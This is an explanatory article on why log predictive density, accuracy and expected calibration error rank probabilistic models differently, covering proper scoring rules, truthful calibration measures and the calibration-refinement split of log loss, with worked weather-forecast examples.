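# Log predictive density, accuracy and calibration error: why they rank the same models differently

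## What do the three scores measure?

A probabilistic model answers with probabilities, as when an image classifier gives a photograph 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "toad". Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top answer is right. Calibration error is the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The expected log predictive density, or elpd, is the average logarithm of the probability the model gives to what happens. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fine-tuned language models, describes accuracy, calibration error and a sign-reversed log score as the standard set in nearly all work on the problem it addresses.

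The same models can rank differently on each of these scores. To see why, we first need to know what the scores evaluate, and then the exact definition of each.

### The predictive distribution

A predictive distribution is the probabilities a model assigns to the possible outcomes for one input. With K classes, it is a list of K numbers that sum to one. For a continuous outcome, such as tomorrow's temperature, it is a density, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that the outcome falls in that interval. Networks usually produce a density by outputting its parameters. In the most common design, described in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), the network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian.

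Researchers score predictive distributions on held-out data, meaning cases that were not used to fit the model. Scores on the training data overstate how well a model predicts new cases, because a flexible model can fit the noise in its training data.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and $w$ denotes one complete setting of them. For an input $x$, that setting gives a predictive distribution $p(y \mid x, w)$. Ordinary training searches for a single good setting $\hat w$. The result is a point-estimate network, whose predictive distribution is $p(y \mid x, \hat w)$.

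A deep ensemble repeats the training several times from different random seeds. The repeats end in different places, and the networks disagree somewhat about new inputs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, give each of the M networks equal weight and average their probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

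A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weight settings chosen before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $D$ into a posterior, $p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$, which is large for settings that are plausible beforehand and also fit the data. The network then predicts with all settings at once, each counting in proportion to its posterior probability:

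$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. For a network with millions of weights nobody can compute the integral exactly, so researchers draw S settings from the posterior and take a plain average:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s), \qquad w_s \sim p(w \mid D)$$

If one draw gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.5, their average is 0.7. The deep ensemble averages predictions in the same way and differs only in where its weights come from.

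The draws are also approximate. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, replaces the true posterior with a separate Gaussian for each weight and draws 100 settings. Samplawski's group draws 10. Sommer, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of weights and samples most often where the posterior is high. Their full version of one image classifier averages over 1,600 settings, 100 from each of 16 chains. A published score for a "Bayesian" network therefore measures the model and the approximation together. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, define "model" to include the posterior approximation.

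### Expected log predictive density

Let $p(y \mid x)$ now stand for the true process that generates outcomes, and $q(y \mid x)$ for a model's predictive distribution, however the model arrived at it. The elpd is the log probability that the model would give to a new outcome, averaged over the outcomes that the true process would produce:

$$\text{elpd}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\int p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x)\, dy\right]$$

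When the outcomes are classes, a sum replaces the integral. Higher scores are better, and the unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) define elpd this way for a single new data point in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, and much of the current vocabulary comes from them.

Why the logarithm? One good reason is a short piece of algebra. For any outcome,

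$$\log q(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

Averaging both sides over the true process turns the left side into the elpd. The first term on the right becomes a constant C that depends on the world and on no model. The last term becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\text{elpd}(q) = C - \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

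The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the prediction matches the truth. So ranking models by elpd is the same as ranking them by closeness to the truth, as measured by this divergence. It also follows that reporting the true probabilities gives the highest possible elpd.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 and a model says 0.9. Its elpd is 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.765. A model that said 0.7 would get the best possible score, 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.611. The difference, 0.154 nats, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An elpd is hard to interpret on its own because the best possible score depends on the task. A score of −0.611 is perfect here but would be poor for an event that is nearly certain. Differences between models on the same task are easier to interpret, since the best possible score is the same for each model and cancels.

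In practice the true process is unknown and the elpd is out of reach. But held-out cases are draws from that process, so an average over n of them is an estimate:

$$\text{log score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(y_i \mid x_i)$$

As Deshpande's group points out, the law of large numbers carries this average to the elpd as the test set grows, provided that the cases are independent draws from the process of interest and the elpd is finite. The model itself may be quite wrong about the world; the estimate still converges. (With a finite test set there is sampling error, which matters when two models are close.)

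Raising *e* to the log score makes it easier to interpret, because the result is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual outcomes. A log score of −0.69 corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.5.

For continuous outcomes, a density can exceed one, which makes its logarithm positive. A Gaussian forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has a peak density of 3.99 per metre, whose logarithm is 1.38. The same forecast has a peak density of 0.0399 per centimetre, whose logarithm is −3.22. The sign of a log density therefore means nothing by itself. Changing the units does not affect the ranking of models, because it shifts every model's log density by the same amount, ln 100.

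The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in a 1952 paper on rational decisions, as a basis for paying people who supply probability estimates. Two years earlier, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had published a different score, for verifying weather forecasts. Now called the Brier score, it is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes.

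### One quantity under many names

The log score goes by half a dozen names across statistics and machine learning, and the same name can have different meanings. Gelman and his co-authors reserve "elpd" for one new data point. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), two of whom also co-wrote the earlier definition, use the term for the sum over n new points in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*.

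The meaning of LPPD (log pointwise predictive density) has drifted further. In Gelman's usage, it is a sum over the data used to fit the model, so it overestimates performance on new data. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an average over held-out data, which is the log score as defined above. *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* (2024) applies the word "expected" to a sum over a test set, although that sum involves no expectation over the true process.

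| Name | Taken over | Form | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| elpd | the true process | one new point, or a sum over n points | higher |
| lppd in Gelman and colleagues | the data used for fitting | sum | higher |
| LPPD in recent work on Bayesian networks | held-out data | sum or average | higher |
| log score, test log-likelihood | held-out data | average | higher |
| log loss, NLL (negative log-likelihood), NLPD, cross-entropy | usually held-out data; also the usual training loss | sum or average, sign reversed | lower |
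| perplexity | held-out text | *e* raised to the average log loss | lower |

Summing log predictive density over test cases instead of averaging it doesn't change how models rank on one test set, since the sum is just the average times the number of cases. But comparing numbers from different papers can mislead, because a gap of 0.02 nats per case becomes 200 nats when summed over 10,000 cases.

Sometimes a reader has to infer from the size of the figures whether they are sums or averages. The stopping-rule paper by Sommer and colleagues gives LPPD as a sum in its appendix, but its table for Imagenette, a collection of about 13,000 photographs, lists −1.61 for single networks and −0.91 for a deep ensemble. If −0.91 were a sum over even a tenth of those photographs, the ensemble would have given the right class a typical probability of more than 99.9%. The figures are almost certainly averages,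 which puts the ensemble's typical probability at about 40%.

### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy needs only the class with the highest probability. Write $\hat y_i$ for that class in case i. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. A top class with 0.51 and a top class with 0.99 count the same.

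Calibration is about whether the 0.51 and the 0.99 mean what they appear to mean. If a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. For classifiers, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, apply the condition to the top class alone. With $\hat P$ for the model's confidence, that is, the probability it gives to its top class, perfect calibration means

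$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should turn out right. A finite test set may contain no two predictions with exactly the same confidence, so one cannot check the condition value by value. The usual remedy is to sort the predictions into M bins of equal width by confidence, and to compare, within each bin $B_m$, the share of correct predictions with the average confidence. The expected calibration error, ECE, is the weighted average of the gaps:

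$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is a perfect score. The measure comes from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. Guo and colleagues used it as their main metric in the 2017 paper that drew wide attention to overconfident networks.

ECE checks only the probability that a model gives to its top class. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adopts this condition as more practical than a stricter one, which requires every probability in the list to match the corresponding frequency. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) gives the example of two models that assign the same highest probability to "no creature" for the same image, but divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". ECE treats the two predictions alike, although the difference may matter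 for a self-driving car.

The log score carries over unchanged to continuous outcomes, but accuracy and ECE need substitutes because their formulas apply only to classes. Researchers commonly report the root mean squared error of the point prediction in place of accuracy. To assess calibration, they can check coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's prediction intervals.

### Five forecasts scored by hand

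Suppose a model forecasts the weather for five days, with three possible outcomes each day. The last column is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred.

| Day | Dry | Rain | Snow | Outcome | Top class right? | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | dry | yes | −0.105 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | dry | no | −2.526 |
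| 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | rain | yes | −0.357 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | snow | yes | −0.357 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | rain | no | −0.916 |

The top class is right on three days of five, so accuracy is 0.60.

For ECE, take five bins of width 0.2. Days 1 and 2 fall in the highest bin, with average confidence 0.90 and one hit in two, a gap of 0.40. Days 3 and 4 share the next bin, with confidence 0.70 and two hits in two, a gap of 0.30. Day 5 is alone with confidence 0.50 and no hit, a gap of 0.50. Weighting by the share of days in each bin gives

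$$\text{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.40 + 0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.38$$

The model was too confident on days 1 and 2 taken together and not confident enough on days 3 and 4. Because the formula takes absolute values, these errors add up. If all five days were in one bin, with an average confidence of 0.74, the errors would partly cancel and the ECE would be only 0.14. The analyst chooses the number of bins, so an ECE is incomplete unless the binning is reported with it.

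The log probabilities sum to −4.261, so the log score is −0.852 and the log loss is 0.852. The geometric mean probability is about 0.43. Day 2 alone accounts for 59% of the loss, whereas accuracy counts days 2 and 5 equally, as one miss each.

Swapping the day 2 probabilities of the two classes that the model did not favour gives dry 0.02 and snow 0.08. The top class is still rain, with confidence 0.90, and it is still wrong, so accuracy stays at 0.60 and ECE at 0.38. The log score, however, falls from −0.852 to −1.129.

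## Which scores can be improved by reporting false probabilities?

The change to the day 2 forecast altered the log score but left accuracy and ECE unchanged. So a forecaster can sometimes state probabilities other than the true ones without worsening accuracy or ECE, and false probabilities might even improve some scores. Although a model has no motive to cheat, researchers who train or select models by a score that false probabilities improve will tend to end up with models that output false probabilities.

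### Proper and strictly proper scores

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a little calculus shows that the log score is strictly proper. Let p be the true probability of rain and q the reported one. The expected log score is

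$$S(q) = p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

and its slope is

$$S'(q) = \frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}$$

The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the score increases while q is below p, decreases once q is above p, and has its only maximum at q = p.

With more than two outcomes, the result follows from Gibbs' inequality, the fact that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative. The proof uses the fact that ln t is never greater than t − 1, and equals it only at t = 1. Setting t to the ratio of reported to true probability gives

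$$\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k} \;\le\; \sum_k p_k\left(\frac{q_k}{p_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k q_k - \sum_k p_k = 0$$

The left side is the divergence with its sign reversed, and it is zero only when every reported probability is correct.

This table extends the earlier example, in which the true chance of rain was 0.7, to more reports and to accuracy:

| Reported chance of rain | Expected accuracy | Expected log score |
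|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.950 |
| 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.685 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | −1.389 |

If it rains on seven days in ten, reporting a 0.99 probability of rain every day gives a worse average log score than reporting 0.30, even though 0.30 favors the less likely outcome. This is because the 0.99 forecast loses 4.6 nats on each dry day.

A proper score favors honest probabilities only on average. On a single rainy day, a forecast of 0.99 gets a better log score than the honest 0.70. Over ten days, the exaggerated forecast scores better only if it rains on all ten, which has a probability of 2.8%.

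Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Every report above 0.5 makes rain the top class, so 0.51 and 0.99 both score 0.70, and only a report below 0.5 does worse. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists classification error, which is one minus accuracy, among the proper losses. More generally, if someone takes whichever action looks best according to a forecast, scoring the forecast by the resulting reward is proper, because the true probabilities lead to the best action on average. For accuracy, the action is to name a class and the reward is 1 for a right answer. Accuracy is not strictly proper because many different forecasts lead to the same action and so get the same score.

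### Why honest forecasts can have a higher ECE

A forecast's contribution to ECE depends on which other forecasts share its bin, so ECE is not an average of scores given to each case separately. We therefore have to consider a whole set of forecasts at once to determine whether ECE favours honest reporting.

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.9 on half of all days and 0.1 on the other half. One forecaster knows which days are which and reports 0.9 or 0.1. Another reports the base rate, 0.5, every day. The informed forecaster is right on 90% of days and has an elpd of −0.325, compared with 50% and −0.693 for the other. Yet given unlimited data, both have a calibration error of zero. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* that a forecast of the overall frequency can be perfectly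 calibrated and still uninformative.

In a finite sample, the informed forecaster can do worse. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) uses an example with two cases, whose true probabilities of "yes" are 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows the ECE for that example, calculated by comparing the stated probability of "yes" with the frequency of "yes" for each distinct report.

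| Outcomes | Probability | ECE of honest reports (0.25, 0.75) | ECE of constant reports (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| yes, yes | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| no, yes | 9/16 | 0.25 | 0 |
| yes, no | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Expected ECE | | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

The honest forecaster's expected error is twice the constant forecaster's. Using the top class instead narrows the gap, to 0.281 for the honest forecaster and 0.1875 for the constant one. The constant forecaster's error is never larger, whatever the outcomes.

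Hartline and colleagues prove that this holds in general for yes-or-no outcomes: replacing every report with the average report never raises the ECE. Let $w_m$ be the share of cases in bin m, and $g_m$ the gap between frequency and average report there, with its sign. Then

$$\sum_m w_m\,|g_m| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m w_m\, g_m\Bigr|$$

The left side is the ECE of the varied reports, and the right side is the ECE of the constant report. The constant report puts all cases into one bin, where gaps in opposite directions cancel. The same inequality applies to top-class confidence as long as the top classes stay the same. In the five-day weather example, stating the average confidence of 0.74 every day would have cut the ECE from 0.38 to 0.14 without any new knowledge of the weather.

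More data reduces the problem, but more bins make it worse. For 10,000 cases with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling noise alone gives honest reports an expected ECE of about 0.010 with 10 bins and about 0.031 with 100 bins. A constant report of 0.5 has an expected ECE of about 0.003. Lu and colleagues show that, for n cases and m bins, the honest forecaster's error scales as $\sqrt{m/n}$ and the constant forecaster's as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

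Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) warned in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that constant uniform predictions minimize ECE. With ten equally common classes, a model that always gives each class a probability of 0.1 is right a tenth of the time, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero. They add that ECE is therefore lowest at an infinite temperature, where temperature scaling makes all the probabilities equal. This is true only when the temperature is actually infinite. At any finite temperature the top class stays the same, so a model with 80% accuracy keeps that accuracy even when a very high temperature lowers its confidence to barely above 0.1, and its ECE is then almost 0.7.

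### Calibration measures that reward honesty

In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) began the study of whether a calibration measure can avoid this flaw. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimizes expected error, at least approximately, by reporting them.

Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve, since a measure that gives every forecaster zero is truthful. A useful calibration measure must also be complete and sound. It is complete if the average error of correct forecasts goes to zero as the sample grows, and sound if the average error of wrong forecasts does not. Log loss is truthful but not complete, because an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611 nats a day, however many days go by. Other strictly proper scores are also incomplete, so they can't measure calibration alone.

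Haghtalab's group studied forecasts made one after another, with each outcome known before the next forecast. This gives a dishonest forecaster more opportunity to reduce calibration error. Suppose the weather follows a three-day cycle in which the first day is a coin flip between rain and dry, the second is certain to be dry and the third is certain to be rainy. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. The coin flips rarely split exactly in half, so some calibration error usually remains. A dishonest forecaster also says 0.5 on the first day. If it rains, they say 0.5 again on the second day, knowing that it will be dry. If the first day is dry, they say 0.5 on the third day instead, knowing that it will rain. Every cycle then has two forecasts of 0.5 and exactly one rainy day among them, so the calibration error is zero. But the log loss doubles from 0.231 to 0.462 nats a day, because the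 dishonest forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to a certain outcome once per cycle.

To discourage false reporting, Haghtalab and colleagues compute a smoothed version of calibration error on randomly chosen subsets of the days and average the results. A forecaster doesn't know which past errors will count, and so can't cancel them by misreporting later probabilities. The error from honest reporting is then at most a constant multiple of the lowest error any strategy can achieve.

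Test sets for classifiers are simpler, because the model makes all its predictions before anyone compares them with the outcomes. For this setting Hartline's group found a measure that is exactly truthful, complete and sound, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It divides the reports into two bins at a boundary b, adds up the differences between reports $q_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) in each bin, squares the two sums, and averages over all positions of b between 0 and 1:

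$$\text{ATB}(q, y) = \mathbb{E}_{b}\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,q_i<b}(q_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_{i:\,q_i\ge b}(q_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\right]$$

The important detail is that nothing is divided by the size of a bin. With ECE, pooling cases averages out their noise, and that is what makes the constant report attractive. With ATB, the variances of independent outcomes simply add, so the noise comes to the same total however the reports sort the cases into bins. For true probabilities $p_i$, this gives

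$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ATB}(q, y)] = \text{ATB}(q, p) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i)$$

Only the first term depends on the reports, and honest reports make it zero.

In the two-case example, the honest and the constant forecaster have the same expected ATB, 0.094, so honesty is no longer a disadvantage. The constant reports are too high by 0.25 in one case and too low by 0.25 in the other, and the errors cancel. Honest reports score better when the cases are drawn at random. If each of the two cases is equally likely to have a true probability of 0.25 or 0.75, the expected ATB is 0.094 for the honest forecaster and 0.125 for the constant one.

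Those two numbers are the forecasters' Brier scores divided by the number of cases. Hartline and colleagues prove that this is true of any calibrated forecaster when the cases are independent draws. ATB therefore still favours the more informative of two perfectly calibrated models, which is a drawback for someone who wants to measure calibration alone, though the margin disappears as the test set grows.

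Lu and colleagues extend the approach to many classes. Scoring top-class confidence needs an extra correction, because a forecaster can change which class is on top and therefore which event is scored. They add the model's error rate divided by n, which restores truthfulness and becomes negligible in large samples.

They also tested the measures on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using versions of a network saved at different points in training. The relation between the usual confidence-based calibration error and the error rate reversed when they increased the number of bins from 5 to 2,000. With the truthful measures, versions that made fewer mistakes had lower calibration error for both numbers of bins. The test set had 5,000 images, so 2,000 bins held an average of 2.5 images each, and much of the usual error with that many bins must be noise. The guarantee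 behind the stable rankings covers only models that are already close to calibrated, and Lu's group warns that language models may not be after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound calibration measure is exactly truthful for forecasts made in sequence. For measures that ignore the order of the forecasts, the argument uses n days on which rain is a coin flip, followed by n days of certain rain. Suppose all the coin-flip days stay dry. A forecaster who keeps saying 0.5 through the rainy days looks perfectly calibrated, because it rained on exactly half of the days. An honest forecaster switches to 1 for the rainy days, which leaves n forecasts of 0.5 with no rain on any of them. A complete and sound measure must favour the first record once n is large.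 But the chance of such a dry run is only $2^{-n}$, and the paper also constructs measures under which lying gains almost nothing over long sequences.

*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar conflict when the measure must also limit the losses of anyone who acts on the forecasts. The conflict largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities. Neither result rules out a measure that is exactly truthful on an ordinary test set of independent cases.

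### Locality

Many scores are strictly proper, including the Brier score, but the log score differs from the others in being local, which means that it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to what happened. On day 4 of the weather example it snowed, and the model had given snow 0.70, rain 0.25 and dry weather 0.05. If the model had given rain and dry weather 0.15 each, its log score would have been the same, but its Brier score would have changed.

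With three or more outcomes, the only proper local scores are the log score and versions of it made by multiplying by a positive constant or adding a number that depends only on the outcome. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) credits this result to Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979).

If we assume that the score has a smooth formula, we can see why in a few steps. Let $s_k(q_k)$ be the score when outcome k occurs. The forecaster's expected score is $\sum_k p_k s_k(q_k)$, and the reported probabilities must sum to one. For the honest report to be the best one, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must bring no gain, so

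$$p_j\, s_j'(p_j) = p_k\, s_k'(p_k) \quad \text{for every pair } j, k$$

If we hold $p_j$ fixed and vary $p_k$, adjusting the probability of a third outcome to keep the total at 1, the left side stays the same, so the right side must too. Hence $x\,s_k'(x)$ is constant, which means $s_k(x)$ is a constant times $\ln x$, plus another constant. This argument needs at least three outcomes. With only two, every score is local anyway, because the probability of "yes" determines the probability of "no".

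One argument for local scores, which depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, is that nonlocal scores can favor a forecast that gave that outcome a lower probability. Suppose it snows. Forecast A gave snow 0.50, rain 0.50 and dry weather 0, while forecast B gave them 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The Brier score, summed over the three classes, is 0.50 for A and 0.41 for B. B gets the better (lower) score because it divided the remaining probability more evenly. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues that nonlocal scores can produce "unfortunate" evaluations and recommends always including the log score.

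Du has another argument, which applies to continuous outcomes. The log score ranks forecasts the same way after any smooth change of variable, such as forecasting the logarithm of rainfall instead of rainfall, and not just after a change of units. Nonlocal scores may reverse their ranking after such a change.

In a single case, a local score uses only the probability given to the outcome that occurred, but over many cases it uses the rest of the forecast too. On rainy days it uses the probability of rain, and on dry days the probability of dry weather. This is how it can be strictly proper. It would also distinguish Pavlovic's two models, which differ only on "person" and "animal", once enough people and animals had appeared.

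A more serious objection concerns very small probabilities. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites Selten's 1998 criticism that the log score is unbounded and sensitive to small changes in the forecast. If a model gives an event a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, and the event happens, the probability differs by less than 0.001 but the score falls by 6.9 nats. That lowers the average over 1,000 cases by 0.007 nats. A probability of zero would make the average minus infinity, however good the other 999 forecasts were.

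Locality also means that the log score gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, and two forecasts had the same density at exactly 20. One put most of its remaining probability between 18 and 22, and the other put most of it around 35. Both get the same log score for that day, whereas the CRPS would give the first a better score.

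## How can three models each come first on one score?

A model that gives every input the same forecast can have an ECE of zero, and an overconfident forecast scores the same accuracy as a calibrated one that picks the same class. Models with different faults can therefore come first on different scores, as a small example with three models shows.

Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question about every input. For half of the inputs the chance of "yes" is 0.9, and for the other half it is 0.4. Model A tells the two groups apart but is far too confident. Model B gives every input 0.65, the overall frequency of "yes". Model C also tells the groups apart, but its forecasts are too close to the average. The table shows expected scores on an unlimited test set, so they contain no sampling noise.

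| Model | "Yes" in the 0.9 group | "Yes" in the 0.4 group | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | **0.75** | 0.24 | 1.159 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0** | 0.647 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.125 | **0.540** |
| True probabilities | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.499 |

Model A has the highest accuracy because it is the only one that predicts "no" in the 0.4 group. It is right on 60% of the inputs in that group and 90% in the other, an average of 75%. B and C predict "yes" every time, which is right 65% of the time.

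B has the lowest ECE, 0, because its confidence is always 0.65 and it is right on 65% of inputs. A answers "yes" in the 0.9 group and "no" in the 0.4 group, both with confidence 0.99, but is right on only 75% of inputs, so its ECE is 0.24. C's confidence is 0.10 too low in the 0.9 group. In the 0.4 group it is 0.15 too high, because C answers "yes" with confidence 0.55 and is right only 40% of the time. C's ECE is the average of these two gaps, 0.125.

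C has the lowest log loss. A has the highest, because a quarter of its answers are wrong and its loss on each one is 4.6 nats. Those errors make up more than 99% of its total loss. The geometric mean of the probabilities that A gave to the actual outcomes is 0.31, compared with 0.52 for B and 0.58 for C. Although A is the most accurate of the three, its log loss is higher than the 0.693 that a model would get by giving "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time.

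The true probabilities tie with A on accuracy and with B on ECE, and they beat C on log loss. No model can do better on any of the three scores, so the scores differ only in which imperfect model they rank first.

### Splitting the log loss in two

A model can have a poor log loss because its probabilities don't match the observed frequencies, or because it gives the same forecast to cases that differ. We can measure the two faults separately.

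Take all the cases that receive the same forecast $s$, a list of probabilities $s_k$, and let $c_k$ be the frequency of outcome k among them. Their average log loss is

$$-\sum_k c_k \ln s_k \;=\; \sum_k c_k \ln\frac{c_k}{s_k} \;-\; \sum_k c_k \ln c_k$$

The sum with the ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the frequencies and the forecast. The remaining term is the entropy of the frequencies, written H(c), and it is the log loss these cases would have if the model had given the frequencies as its forecast. Averaging over all the forecasts S that the model makes gives

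$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KL}(c(S)\,\|\,S)\bigr]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(c(S))\bigr]}_{\text{refinement loss}}$$

This is almost the same algebra that showed elpd to be a constant minus a divergence, except that it compares each forecast with the frequency among all the inputs that get that forecast, rather than with the true probability for each input. The comparison therefore depends on which inputs the model groups together.

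The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a split of this kind for the Brier score in 1973. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives his version as a calibration term, minus a "resolution" term for how far the frequencies differ from the base rate, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the base rate. Refinement loss is the uncertainty minus the resolution. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, proved that every proper score for a yes-or-no event splits into calibration and refinement. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived the split for any finite number of outcomes.

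For the three models, the split gives:

| Model | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.660 | 0.499 | 1.159 |
| B | 0 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| C | 0.041 | 0.499 | 0.540 |

A and C have the same refinement loss because both give the two groups different forecasts. If we replaced each forecast with the frequency observed for it, both models would output the true probabilities. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) describe refinement as the best score possible when all cases in a group get the same forecast. They show that the observed frequency achieves this score under every proper scoring rule.

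B's refinement loss is 0.148 nats higher than A's and C's because B doesn't distinguish between the groups. A model that does distinguish them beats B on log loss only if its calibration loss is less than 0.148 nats, which is true of C but not A. About 89% of A's calibration loss comes from the 0.4 group, where it gives "yes" a probability of only 0.01. Softening A's forecasts to 0.85 and 0.15, as temperature scaling could, would reduce its log loss to 0.596 and put it ahead of B.

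A is the more informative model, because anyone who had A's forecasts could ignore them and still produce B's. Bröcker notes that even in such a case, you can't tell in advance which of two uncalibrated forecasts will score better, because poor calibration in one may outweigh poor resolution in the other.

Calibrated forecasters are simpler to compare. DeGroot and Fienberg call one calibrated forecaster at least as refined as another if adding randomness to the first's forecasts can reproduce the statistical behaviour of the second's. The least refined forecaster gives the base rate every day, and the most refined gives only 0 or 1 and is always right. Roughly, a more refined forecaster puts more of their forecasts near 0 or 1. For many pairs, neither forecaster can imitate the other this way, so refinement doesn't rank them, and their ranking may depend on the scoring rule.

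### Why accuracy isn't refinement

The log loss has a calibration part and a refinement part, but these do not correspond to ECE and accuracy. Models A and C have exactly the same refinement loss, yet A's accuracy is 0.75 and C's is 0.65.

The difference comes from C's forecast of 0.55 in the 0.4 group. That forecast is off by only 0.15, but it is on the wrong side of one half, so C's top answer is wrong more often than it needs to be. A's forecast for the same group is off by 0.39, but its top answer is still the best one available.

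The error rate is also a proper loss, so we can split it too. A's error rate of 0.25 and B's of 0.35 are entirely refinement loss. C's 0.35 consists of a refinement loss of 0.25 and a calibration loss of 0.10, because replacing 0.55 with 0.40 would change the top answer and correct a net 10% of all cases. A has by far the largest calibration loss under log loss but none under the error rate, because a calibration error affects accuracy only when it changes the top answer.

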